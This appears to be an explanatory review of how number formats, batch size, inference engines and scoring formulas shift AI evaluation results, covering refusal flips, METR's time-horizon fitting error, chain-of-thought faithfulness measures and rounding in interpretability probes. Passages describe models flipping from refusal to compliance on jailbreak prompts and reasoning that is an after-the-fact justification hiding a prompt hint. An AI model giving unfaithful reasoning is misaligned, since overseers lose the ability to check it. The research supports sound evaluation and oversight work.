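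Close choices between tokens normally occur at a small share of positions, but in one small model, bf16 makes them the usual case. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin, 2026) measured how well Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, predicts the next token of Wikipedia text. The model's loss was 4.55 in fp32, equivalent to choosing among about 95 equally likely tokens, and 6.68 in bf16, equivalent to choosing among about 800.

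The model's median logit is 1,061, while its top two logits typically differ by only 0.73. bf16 rounds to multiples of 4 just below 1,024 and to multiples of 8 just above it. Logits of 1,061.0 and 1,060.3 therefore both round to 1,064, as does everything else between 1,060 and 1,068. fp16 rounds to whole numbers in this range, which is still too coarse for the typical gap.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so in exact arithmetic, adding 1,000 to all of them changes no probability. In bf16, however, the large offset that these logits share uses up the digits needed to tell the tokens apart. Salishev and colleagues attribute 1.7 points of the 2.1-point increase to the layer that computes the logits and the other 0.4 to attention.

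With bf16 weights and fp32 arithmetic, the loss was 4.56. The stored weights were therefore precise enough, and LayerCast, which uses the same combination of formats, would fix the problem. The format hardly mattered for the other networks in the study. Switching from fp32 to bf16 changed an image classifier's accuracy by at most 0.46 points.

This is a very large shift for Pythia-70M on its own, and it could reverse the result of a comparison with another model. A researcher who ran Pythia-70M and a larger model in bf16 might attribute the larger model's advantage to its size when it came mostly from the number format.

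### Do refusals change with batch size?

A rounding difference can change the result of a safety test if two tokens are nearly tied and one begins a refusal while the other begins a helpful answer to a dangerous question. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often this happens when only the batch changes and tested whether safety behaviour is more fragile than other behaviour.

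The protocol runs the same prompt under two or more batch conditions, with the same weights and greedy decoding, and counts a flip when the response's label changes, for instance from refusal to compliance. Each prompt is compared only with itself, so differences in difficulty between prompts don't affect the comparison.

A flip on a safety prompt might only mean that batching makes all answers slightly unstable. Kadadekar therefore applied the same batch changes to three families of safety tasks and three of capability tasks. The safety tasks contain harmful instructions, jailbreak prompts (which try to get round a model's refusals) and questions that invite social bias. The capability tasks test knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The two groups are matched in how the program runs and scores them, but individual harmful prompts are not paired with harmless ones.

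An initial study covered 31,410 scored answers from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, at batch sizes from 1 to 32. Safety labels flipped in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. In a smaller repeat, using prompts selected to make flips more likely, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%. Taken alone, these results would suggest that batching affects safety behaviour three or four times as much as capability.

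Re-scoring removed most of the effect. Kadadekar read 63 of the answers that seemed to have flipped and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were mistakes by the automatic scorer, which could label a refusal differently because its wording had changed. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or roughly one real flip in a test with 500 prompts. This is close to the unreviewed capability rate, so scoring errors may explain much of the original gap. Only one person did the review, so the corrected rate is a rough estimate.

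The gap also disappeared when Kadadekar tested more models. Across 15 models and 127,224 records, safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Safety flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39% across individual models, so a result from three models depended heavily on which three were tested. The kind of alignment training did not predict a model's flip rate. The averages for four kinds of training were within 0.28 percentage points of each other, although 15 models are too few to rule out a modest difference.

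How often batching changed a model's text at all was a better predictor of the safety flip rate, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a label can flip only if the text changes. It is still useful, because an evaluator can compare texts without judging whether they are harmful, and then check refusals more closely in the models that vary most.

The flips had no consistent direction either. In the 15-model study, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In a separate study of continuous batching, in which a server adds new requests to a batch as others finish, 28 of 31 flips went towards unsafe answers. The study found no overall change in safety, but it could have detected only a change of 4.7 points or more. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the prompts had shared a batch. The 28 flips justify a larger test but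 are too few to show that shared servers make models less safe.

Testing more models with better scoring therefore reversed the claim that safety behaviour is especially sensitive to batching. The results still supported the narrower claim that changing the batch can sometimes turn a refusal into compliance.

### What batch-invariant kernels did

To test whether the order of arithmetic caused the flips, Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the initial study on an H100 GPU, once with vLLM's standard kernels and once with its batch-invariant ones. Nothing else differed between the two runs.

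| Kernels | Prompts | Labels that flipped | Texts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55 | 22 | 25 |
| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

This is strong evidence about the cause, because nothing else changed. It is little help in estimating how common flips are, since all the prompts were already known to be unstable. Even with standard kernels, 33 of the 55 labels did not flip again, so the original flips probably also depended on other details of the set-up.

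Batch-invariant kernels make a model's answer consistent, but not necessarily safe. If refusal and compliance are nearly tied, the model gives the same response every time, and that response may be compliance. Test results obtained with these kernels apply to a public service only if it runs the same kernels. Some operators will not want to, because these kernels are slower. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the deployed system's batch size and kernels.

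All these models were small, and every test used greedy decoding. Larger models, models split across many GPUs and randomly sampled answers could have different flip rates.

### Differences between inference engines

An inference engine, such as vLLM, is a program that runs a finished model and generates its answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. They ran five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Every run used fp16, greedy decoding, one prompt at a time and the same type of GPU.

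In Yuan and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was the model that varied most in accuracy. It solved 78.5% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K with the reference program and 61.9% with an engine called Ollama, the largest gap at 16.6 points. With llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM, it scored within 0.25 points of the reference.

Pape and colleagues then changed one feature of an engine at a time. GPQA, in the table, is a set of difficult science questions.

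| Change to the engine | Model | Benchmark | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama: turn off the repetition penalty | DeepSeek 7B | GSM8K | +11.67 |
| Ollama: remove an extra start marker | DeepSeek 7B | GSM8K | +7.35 |
| Ollama: remove an extra start marker | Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | +8.34 |
| LMDeploy: remove an extra start marker | DeepSeek 7B | GSM8K | +4.70 |
| Ollama: turn off prefix caching | DeepSeek 7B | GPQA | +3.54 |
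| LMDeploy: break ties as PyTorch does | DeepSeek 7B | GPQA | −3.54 |
| vLLM: turn off prefix caching | DeepSeek 7B | GSM8K | 0.00 |

The differences in the first four rows come from software defaults, not rounding, and anyone who knows about these defaults can correct them. Ollama by default lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, which probably hurts its maths results, because the working has to repeat numbers. Ollama and LMDeploy also added a hidden marker to the start of some prompts, even though the researchers had already prepared the full prompt.

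Numerical effects were smaller and had no consistent direction. For example, turning off prefix caching raised some scores and lowered others. Prefix caching stores the results computed for the start of a prompt and reuses them later, which splits the prompt into pieces and changes the order in which numbers are added. On GSM8K, none of the numerical changes moved a score by more than about one point, and processing four prompts at once instead of one moved scores by about half a point at most.

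The most relevant result for safety comes from JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to bypass refusals. The success rate of these attacks on the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B consistently resisted them. Pape and colleagues traced causes only on the maths and science benchmarks, so the share of this difference due to rounding is unknown. Ollama's hidden defaults affected the DeepSeek model's maths results and could well have contributed here too.

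*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) also found that the choice of inference engine can change scores under greedy decoding. The study compared three models on five engines and six benchmarks, and scores differed more on factual questions than on tests of social bias. Like Kadadekar's 15-model result, this counts against the idea that safety-related behaviour breaks first.

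### When flips cancel and when they reorder two models

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from LLaDA, a language model that refines its text over several steps instead of writing it strictly from left to right. When the GPU was changed, LLaDA's accuracy on the reasoning benchmark WinoGrande stayed at 73.48%, but 0.63% of its answers changed, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

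Such an exact balance is partly luck. If f answers flip and each is equally likely to go either way, the net change is typically about √f answers. Ten flips usually change a score by about three answers, and 1,000 flips by about 32. The net change grows more slowly than the number of questions, so it matters less on a long benchmark than on a short one.

If model A answers 141 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly and model B answers 139, A leads by one percentage point. If a new batch size then flips 10 of each model's answers (5%) at random, the 20 flips typically change A's lead by √20, or about 4.5 questions, more than twice the original two-question lead.

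| A's lead before the change | Chance that B moves ahead | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 2 questions (1 point) | 25% | 16% |
| 10 questions (5 points) | 0.6% | 1.5% |

With 20,000 questions and the same flip rate, the lead would typically change by about 45 questions, or 0.2 points, which is too little to reverse a one-point lead. If the flip rate were instead 0.16%, Kadadekar's estimate for real refusal flips, testing three models on 200 prompts each would produce about one flip in total, so changing the batch size would seldom change which of two models ranks higher.

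Pape and colleagues found a real case of almost the same size. They compared each engine's ranking of the models on each benchmark with the reference program's ranking, and 19 of the 20 matched. The exception was on GPQA, which has 198 questions.

| Program | Qwen3 4B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (transformers) | 71 correct | 66 correct |
| LMDeploy | 70 correct | 71 correct |
| LMDeploy with PyTorch's tie-breaking | 69 correct | 64 correct |

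When two tokens have identical logits, PyTorch picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy picks one arbitrarily. Changing only this tie-breaking rule restored the original order, with the same five-question lead. The two models whose ranks changed were too close to separate anyway, since a score of about 35% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points. Repeating the test would not have revealed the problem, because each program's original scores were identical in all 12 runs. An evaluator has to vary the set-up to measure this part of the noise floor.

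Flips do not cancel out when something pushes them in one direction. If all 10 flips in the 200-question example lowered model A's score, it would lose five percentage points, and a longer benchmark would not reduce the loss. Ollama's repetition penalty affected the DeepSeek model's maths score in this way.

The choice of prompts can make random flips look one-sided. Suppose a safety team runs a model once and keeps only the harmful prompts it refused. When the team reruns those prompts on a second set-up, every flip must be from refusal to compliance, so the model will seem less safe. Running the full set of prompts on both set-ups avoids this by also counting flips from compliance to refusal.

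## The formulas that turn raw results into a safety score

Two evaluators can collect the same answers from a model and publish different scores if they use different formulas. Evaluators usually calculate the published score with a formula, which may fit a curve to the results or divide them by a baseline.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, measures what AI models can do on their own, partly to assess the risks of autonomous systems. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a model succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart of rising time horizons helped prompt calls to slow AI development.

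The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people between one second and more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and uses the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as a task's length. For the 29% of tasks with no usable measurement, it relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure.

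To turn these results into one number, METR fits a logistic curve for each model. The predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), with x = β (ln h − ln t).

When t equals h, x is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 4 hours and β at 1, the curve predicts 80% success on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. The curve also gives an 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is one hour in this example.

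A 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The fit chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. If S is the share of attempts that succeeded on a task, the program maximises the log-likelihood

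L = Σ w · ( S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p) ),

where the sum runs over all tasks. Many tasks come in families of similar ones, so each has a weight w of 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### An unintended penalty on the slope

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program did not maximise L. It maximised

C · L − β², with C = 10.

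The extra term, a form of regularisation, penalises steep curves. Statisticians often add such penalties to prevent overfitting when data is scarce, but METR calls this one a mistake. The term made every curve slightly flatter than the results justified.

The penalty changed h only indirectly. It depends on β alone, so the best fit still has to match the model's weighted average success rate over all the tasks. To do that, a flatter curve has to pivot around the middle of the data, predicting less success on short tasks and more on long ones. This raises the horizon of a strong model, whose 50% point lies among the long tasks, and lowers the horizon of a weak model, whose 50% point lies among the short ones.

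Suppose, for simplicity, that the curve pivots at exactly one hour and the penalty lowers the slope from 1.0 to 0.9.

| Success rate on one-hour tasks | 50% horizon with slope 1.0 | 50% horizon with slope 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (strong model) | 4 hours | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 20% (weak model) | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |

The flatter slope also widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR found that the penalty had generally lowered 80% horizons, especially for earlier models.

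METR fixed the program by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less. Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time, had a corrected estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes. If the correction lowered its estimate by the full 20%, the earlier estimate was about 15 hours.

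Both figures are well within the uncertainty METR already reported. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR computes these intervals by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time.

METR posted a dated correction on its public results page, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists it among the organisation's publications. METR's technical note on the mistake explains the formula and the effect, but not how the mistake was discovered.

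### Other curves for the same results

After the fix, METR tested whether other defensible choices would also have changed the estimates. Many changed the figure for Opus 4.6 by more than the mistake had.

The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If it predicts a 99.9% chance of success and the model fails, that attempt lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure at a predicted 50%. Models sometimes fail trivial tasks, and these failures flatten the whole curve. METR demonstrated this by changing every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9 even though the results had improved, because the curve could now be steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

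METR then fitted about ten alternatives. One gives all models the same slope. Another multiplies the predicted success rate by 0.995, which caps it at 99.5% to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. A third replaces the logistic curve with a Weibull curve, which comes from the study of survival times. Some minimise squared error, which limits the effect of a single surprising failure. Others average the results of tasks of similar length instead of assuming a fixed curve shape.

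METR also estimated the effect of errors in the human times. It judges that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest listed times are probably too long on average, because extreme values in noisy data are often partly the result of error. To adjust for this, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise.

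The table shows four of the fits for Opus 4.6. METR gives the adjusted horizons and the percentage changes, and the approximate unadjusted figures are calculated from these.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each model (METR's method) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic, success limited to 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 7.1 hours |
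| Logistic, one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 7.9 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 6.8 hours |

Using one slope for all models cut the 50% horizon by 30% and raised the 80% horizon by more than a third. Across all the alternatives, the 50% estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% estimates by a factor of 2. Estimates for other models generally changed less, because their 50% points are further from the end of the task list.

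The noise adjustment brings the four curves closer together, but METR warns against relying on the adjustment's exact size. When METR added as much noise as the data probably already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled.

METR tested the curves on task families it had left out of the fit, and the single shared slope predicted the results best. The removed penalty had pulled each slope towards zero, and METR sees no good reason to do that. Constraining the slopes was still a reasonable idea, because pulling them towards their common average improved the predictions, and a stronger pull improved them more.

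In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope worked better than METR's separate slopes, beating them on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy on data from 26 AI models. They then replaced the straight-line relation between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve, which predicted results better still. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart draws both as the same tenfold step. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals, a larger discrepancy than METR found for Opus 4.6 with any of its alternative curves.

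### The choice of tasks, and the trend

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. It estimates that the tasks alone often make the result uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Long tasks are especially scarce, and none takes more than 30 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 tasks longer than 8 hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. The original task list had a similar shortage among shorter tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range where the leading models of 2025 scored.

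A few tasks can substantially change a model's measured horizon. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, and an evaluator worried that models had seen them in training might reasonably leave them out. Doing so changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but cuts it by 40% for Opus 4.6, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four machine-learning tasks explain most of that drop. Opus 4.6 succeeded on them 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 50% for the previous model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine.

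METR noted in January 2026 that combining several people's times on a task with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make the result about 25% longer. METR also ignores failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted each failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent on it, which raised time horizons by 28–47%.

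The growth rate of time horizons is much less sensitive to these choices than any one model's horizon is. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis could not test for the possible bias that would arise if METR's more skilled testers attempted the harder tasks.

The slope penalty raised the latest estimates and lowered the earliest, so it made progress look slightly faster than it was. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6 followed 35 months later. By a rough calculation, horizons doubled every 4.7 months on average between the two if Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, or every 4.5 months if its horizon is 15 hours. At that pace, horizons grow enough in about six weeks to offset a 20% cut.

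The regularisation mistake therefore shifted the published horizons, but the claim that they grow exponentially still holds. Nguyen and Fithian, whose method differs much more from METR's, do not dispute that claim either. Some neighbouring models could have swapped ranks, but METR had already warned that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

METR did not immediately adopt the shared slope after the correction. In August 2026 its results page still described a separate logistic curve for each model, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes sections on robustness checks and time-horizon diagnostics. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon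 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks directly address the main weakness because they provide data where the old curves had to extrapolate.

### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

For some safety scores, the formula affects what the number means as well as its size. One example is faithfulness. Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People who oversee a model can read this text for signs of mistakes or bad intentions, but it helps them only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer.

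Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers test it indirectly. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model gives the same answer with most of its reasoning missing, it may have reached that answer before writing any. In another test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue.

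"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" tests whether a 175-billion-parameter model's answers change when its written reasoning is cut short or has mistakes inserted. Each test produces a score, which is zero if the changes never affect the answer. On AQuA algebra problems, the scores were 0.44 for cutting and 0.52 for mistakes. On easy school science questions, they were 0.02 and 0.07. The model answered 96% of the science questions correctly without any reasoning, so it had little need to use what it wrote.

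To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues switched to a cheaper measure that closely tracked the other two. They counted how often a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning:

U = (questions with the same answer both ways) / (all questions).

A high U means the reasoning is counted as unfaithful. Across a family of Anthropic models with 0.8 to 175 billion parameters, U fell as models grew to 13 billion parameters and then rose. The researchers concluded that larger and more capable models reason less faithfully on most of the tasks they studied. If so, anyone choosing a model for high-stakes work would have to give up some accuracy to get reasoning that people can check.

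### Correcting for a favourite letter

The questions were multiple-choice, and weak models often favour one letter regardless of the question. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it scores 100% on U even if its reasoning has nothing to do with the choice. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) proposes a normalised score, U / N, to correct for this. N is the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter when asked twice without reasoning, the second time with the answer options shuffled.

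Four imaginary models show how the division works when each question has four options.

| Model | U | N | U / N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses at random, with or without reasoning | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Guesses without reasoning, always right with it | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Always right, with or without reasoning | 100% | 25% | 4 |

A model that knows the answer picks it wherever a random shuffle puts it, and the answer keeps the same letter a quarter of the time. The model's N is therefore 25%, which multiplies its score by four. N can never exceed 1, so the formula as printed never lowers a score. The correction makes weak models look more faithful only relative to capable ones.

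Bentham and colleagues could not test the Anthropic models, which were not public in all sizes, so they tested three open families on the same question sets. In the Pythia DPO family (0.07 to 2.8 billion parameters), U fell and then rose with size, as in the original study, but it turned at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. Normalisation flattened most of this pattern. The smallest models had mostly been repeating the same answer letter.

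In the Llama 2 family (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), unfaithfulness rose with size under both formulas. The largest model ran with 4-bit weights to fit on the available hardware, so weight precision varied as well as size. Bentham and colleagues cite evidence that such rounding makes little difference in evaluations. The third family, FLAN-T5, showed no clear trend on its own.

The correction therefore undermines the claim that very small models are also unfaithful, at least for Pythia DPO. The better-known claim, that larger models are less faithful, still held for Llama 2 after the recalculation. But its meaning became doubtful, because accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the normalised score across models and question sets, compared with 2.5% of the variation in the original score.

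Part of that correlation comes from the formula itself, because N falls as a model gets more questions right without reasoning. The models in the third and fourth rows of the table are both always right when they reason, but the one that already knew the answers scores four times as high. That is little evidence about whether its reasoning is honest, since a person who knows an answer can still explain it truthfully. The third model, which depends entirely on its reasoning, gets the same score as the one that always picks A. Bentham and colleagues advise against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness, with or without the correction.

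### Comparing faithfulness scores with human judgements

The models in both studies are far behind current ones, and the measures have changed since. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, July 2026) tested newer measures against the human labels in FaithCoT-Bench, a public collection in which people judged about 1,300 pieces of reasoning from four models as faithful or unfaithful.

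One measure removes each step of the reasoning in turn and records how much the probability of the final answer changes. If removing a step lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the step contributes 0.4. The score is the average over all steps, and a higher score is meant to indicate more faithful reasoning.

Angdembay and colleagues compared detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfaithful example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives results for the 633 examples that had all the necessary data. The judge is another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which rated the reasoning using a single fixed prompt. A differently worded prompt might have produced different scores.

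| Detector | All answers | Correct answers only | Incorrect answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing steps, used as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 | n/a | n/a |
| Language-model judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

The step-removal score did worse than a coin flip, so it tended to rate reasoning that people considered faithful as less faithful. Predicting faithfulness from whether the answer was wrong worked much better, although nobody would have that information when monitoring a model on new questions. The judge did best, scoring 0.782 on the full set of labelled examples.

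Angdembay and colleagues suggest that the result is inverted because a model that has really solved a problem can often recover the answer when one step is missing, so removing a step changes little and the score is low. A model that has made up a justification for a fixed answer may depend more closely on the exact text. Among correct answers, reasoning that people judged faithful scored 0.230 on average, while reasoning they judged to be an after-the-fact justification scored 0.405.

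Accuracy again explains much of the result, but the relationship is the reverse of the one in the older studies. Under the 2023 answer-change measure, models that answered more questions correctly tended to look less faithful. But human labelers marked 45% of the reasoning behind wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 14% behind correct ones. Researchers using the two methods could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether more accurate models give more trustworthy explanations.

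Researchers disagree about whether such measures have failed. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning more faithful, still evaluates its results by cutting reasoning short and by replacing it with meaningless filler. It cites a 2025 study by Zaman and Srivastava that ranks these two tests among the most reliable. But a high rank among weak tests would mean little, and Angdembay and colleagues cite work by the same two researchers in which prominent measures often failed to beat random baselines. In the data from Angdembay and colleagues, a score based on how the answer changes as the reasoning gets longer, a method similar to cutting it short, reached only 0.374.

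The human labels are also open to question. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) argues that people cannot see a model's internal computation and so may have no sound basis for judging whether its reasoning reflects that computation. Angdembay and colleagues partly address this by also building examples in which a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer but the written reasoning never mentioned the hint. These examples can be labelled without human judgement, and the step-removal score was again inverted on them.

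They also found that the benchmark's documentation had switched the codes for correct and incorrect answers. The labels themselves were right, and the maintainers corrected the description in July 2026. But anyone who relied on the original description would have swapped the last two columns of the table and concluded that the judge works best where models are wrong, when it actually works worst there.

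## Numerical error in probes and other interpretability measurements

To learn how a model reached an answer, researchers can examine the activations it computes while producing its text. Whether rounding errors in these activations matter depends mainly on what researchers calculate from them.

### Small differences and wide margins

Suppose an activation is 5.01 for one prompt and 5.03 for another. Neighbouring bf16 numbers in this range are 0.03125 apart, so the computer stores 5.0 and 5.03125, and the measured difference is 0.031 instead of 0.02. If the two values are 4.99 and 5.01, both round to 5.0 and the difference disappears. Every stored number is within about 0.2% of the true one, yet the two differences are wrong by 56% and 100%. Numerical analysts call this catastrophic cancellation. Subtraction removes the leading digits that the two numbers share and leaves the last digits,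 which contain the rounding error.

A linear probe is much less sensitive to rounding error. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the total is 2.0 above the threshold and rounding moves it by 0.02, the classification stays the same. A shift of that size can only change the classification of examples within 0.02 of the threshold.

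### An apparent difference between two architectures

Asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the accompanying photograph shows fresh food and dangerous if it shows spoiled food. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two models that read images and text to test whether the models' activations combine the scene with the request.

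Both models process the image before the request, and each position can use information only from earlier positions, so the activations at the image positions can't depend on the request. To check their extraction program, the researchers replaced each request with a fixed placeholder and measured the largest change in those activations, which should have been zero.

It was exactly zero for SmolVLM2-2.2B. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it grew from 0.0175 at the first layer measured to 4.98 at the last, where the standard deviation of the activations is 5.54. At face value, text could reach the image positions in Qwen3-VL-8B's architecture but not in SmolVLM2-2.2B's.

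The actual cause was the length of the prompts. The placeholder and the real requests had different numbers of tokens, so the program padded them to different lengths. As with batch size, a different tensor shape changes the order in which kernels add numbers. In bf16, this changed the rounding at every position, including the image positions.

To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues added neutral filler to the placeholder until it was as long as the real request. At the deepest layer, replacing the real request had moved the image activations by 2.06. The padded placeholder, which contains nothing about the request, moved them by 2.60. They do not state which version they compared the padded placeholder with. The argument works if it was the unpadded placeholder, because then the two versions differed only in length.

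To fix this, the program now pads the real request, the placeholder and a third version with a swapped request to the same length, and stops if the lengths differ. With equal lengths, changing the request changed the image activations by exactly zero in both models. The check can still detect a real effect, since activations in the deep layers changed by up to 155.7 when the researchers put the request before the image.

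None of the paper's reported figures changed, because they compare how well probes rank examples, and the length effect did not reverse those comparisons. The claim about the two architectures would have been reversed, but the researchers caught the mistake before publication, along with others, including a bug that assigned examples to the wrong data splits.

Some rounding noise remains whenever researchers compare activations extracted in separate runs. When two programs processed the same inputs with Qwen3-VL, the typical difference between their activations reached 0.83 at the deepest layer, or 15% of the activations' standard deviation. The researchers therefore extract all versions of a prompt in a single run.

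### A constant made of rounding errors

Subtracting four activations instead of two makes the problem worse. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, studied model merging, in which developers fine-tune copies of a model on different tasks and add the resulting weight changes to the original. Merging sometimes fails, and researchers often blame interference, meaning any effect of the two changes together that is not the sum of their separate effects. At a given layer, it is

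I = h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B) + h(neither),

where h is the activation with the weight changes in brackets. Zhu also wanted to know how much interference each layer creates by itself. To measure this "local generation", G, Zhu gave all four versions of a layer the same input and combined their outputs in the same way.

The subtraction removes everything the four versions have in common and then the separate effect of each task. What remains can be smaller than one rounding step, as in this example:

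| Version of the layer | Exact output | Output in bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither task | 10.00 | 10.0000 |
| Task A | 10.22 | 10.2500 |
| Task B | 10.10 | 10.1250 |
| Both tasks | 10.33 | 10.3125 |
| Interference | 0.01 | −0.0625 |

The bf16 result is six times too large and has the wrong sign.

In bf16, G looked like a universal constant because Zhu's summary values over all layers, for two pairs of tasks and six kinds of prompt, all fell between 0.0101 and 0.0116. When Zhu recomputed G in fp32 from the same inputs, it shrank to 14–23% of its bf16 size. The two versions also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with median cosine similarities of 0.15 to 0.24.

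If the bf16 measurement is the true one plus noise at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between them should equal the ratio of the true size to the bf16 size, and it nearly does. Most of the bf16 figure was therefore rounding error, which does not depend on the task. This explains why the figure hardly varied between tasks.

In fp32, the summary ranged from 0.0012 to 0.0040, and one pair of tasks generated 1.8 to 1.9 times as much interference as the other. These results reverse the conclusion that local generation is constant. They also contradict Zhu's prediction, recorded in advance, that the fp32 values would differ by less than a factor of two.

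Zhu argues that paired contrasts, which compare two conditions on the same prompts, remain valid despite rounding error because both conditions contain the same amount of it. Suppose the true values are 0.002 and 0.004, and rounding adds 0.009 to each. The measured values are then 0.011 and 0.013, so their difference is still correct, but their ratio drops from 2 to 1.2. The ratios between Zhu's two task pairs shrank in this way, to between 1.02 and 1.15 in bf16.

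The error may also shrink the measured difference between the conditions. If the error is at right angles to the signal, as the cosines suggest, the measured size is the square root of the sum of their squared sizes. The measured values in the example would then be 0.0092 and 0.0098, a difference of about 0.0006 instead of 0.002. A bf16 contrast is therefore more reliable for determining which condition is larger than for estimating how much larger it is.

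Zhu's main conclusion, based on experiments in fp32, is that this kind of interference does not cause merges to fail. To check for rounding error, the program shifts each of the four stored activations by half a rounding step and carries the shifts through the subtraction in higher precision. This gives a noise floor, and the program marks any layer whose result is smaller than that floor as uninterpretable.

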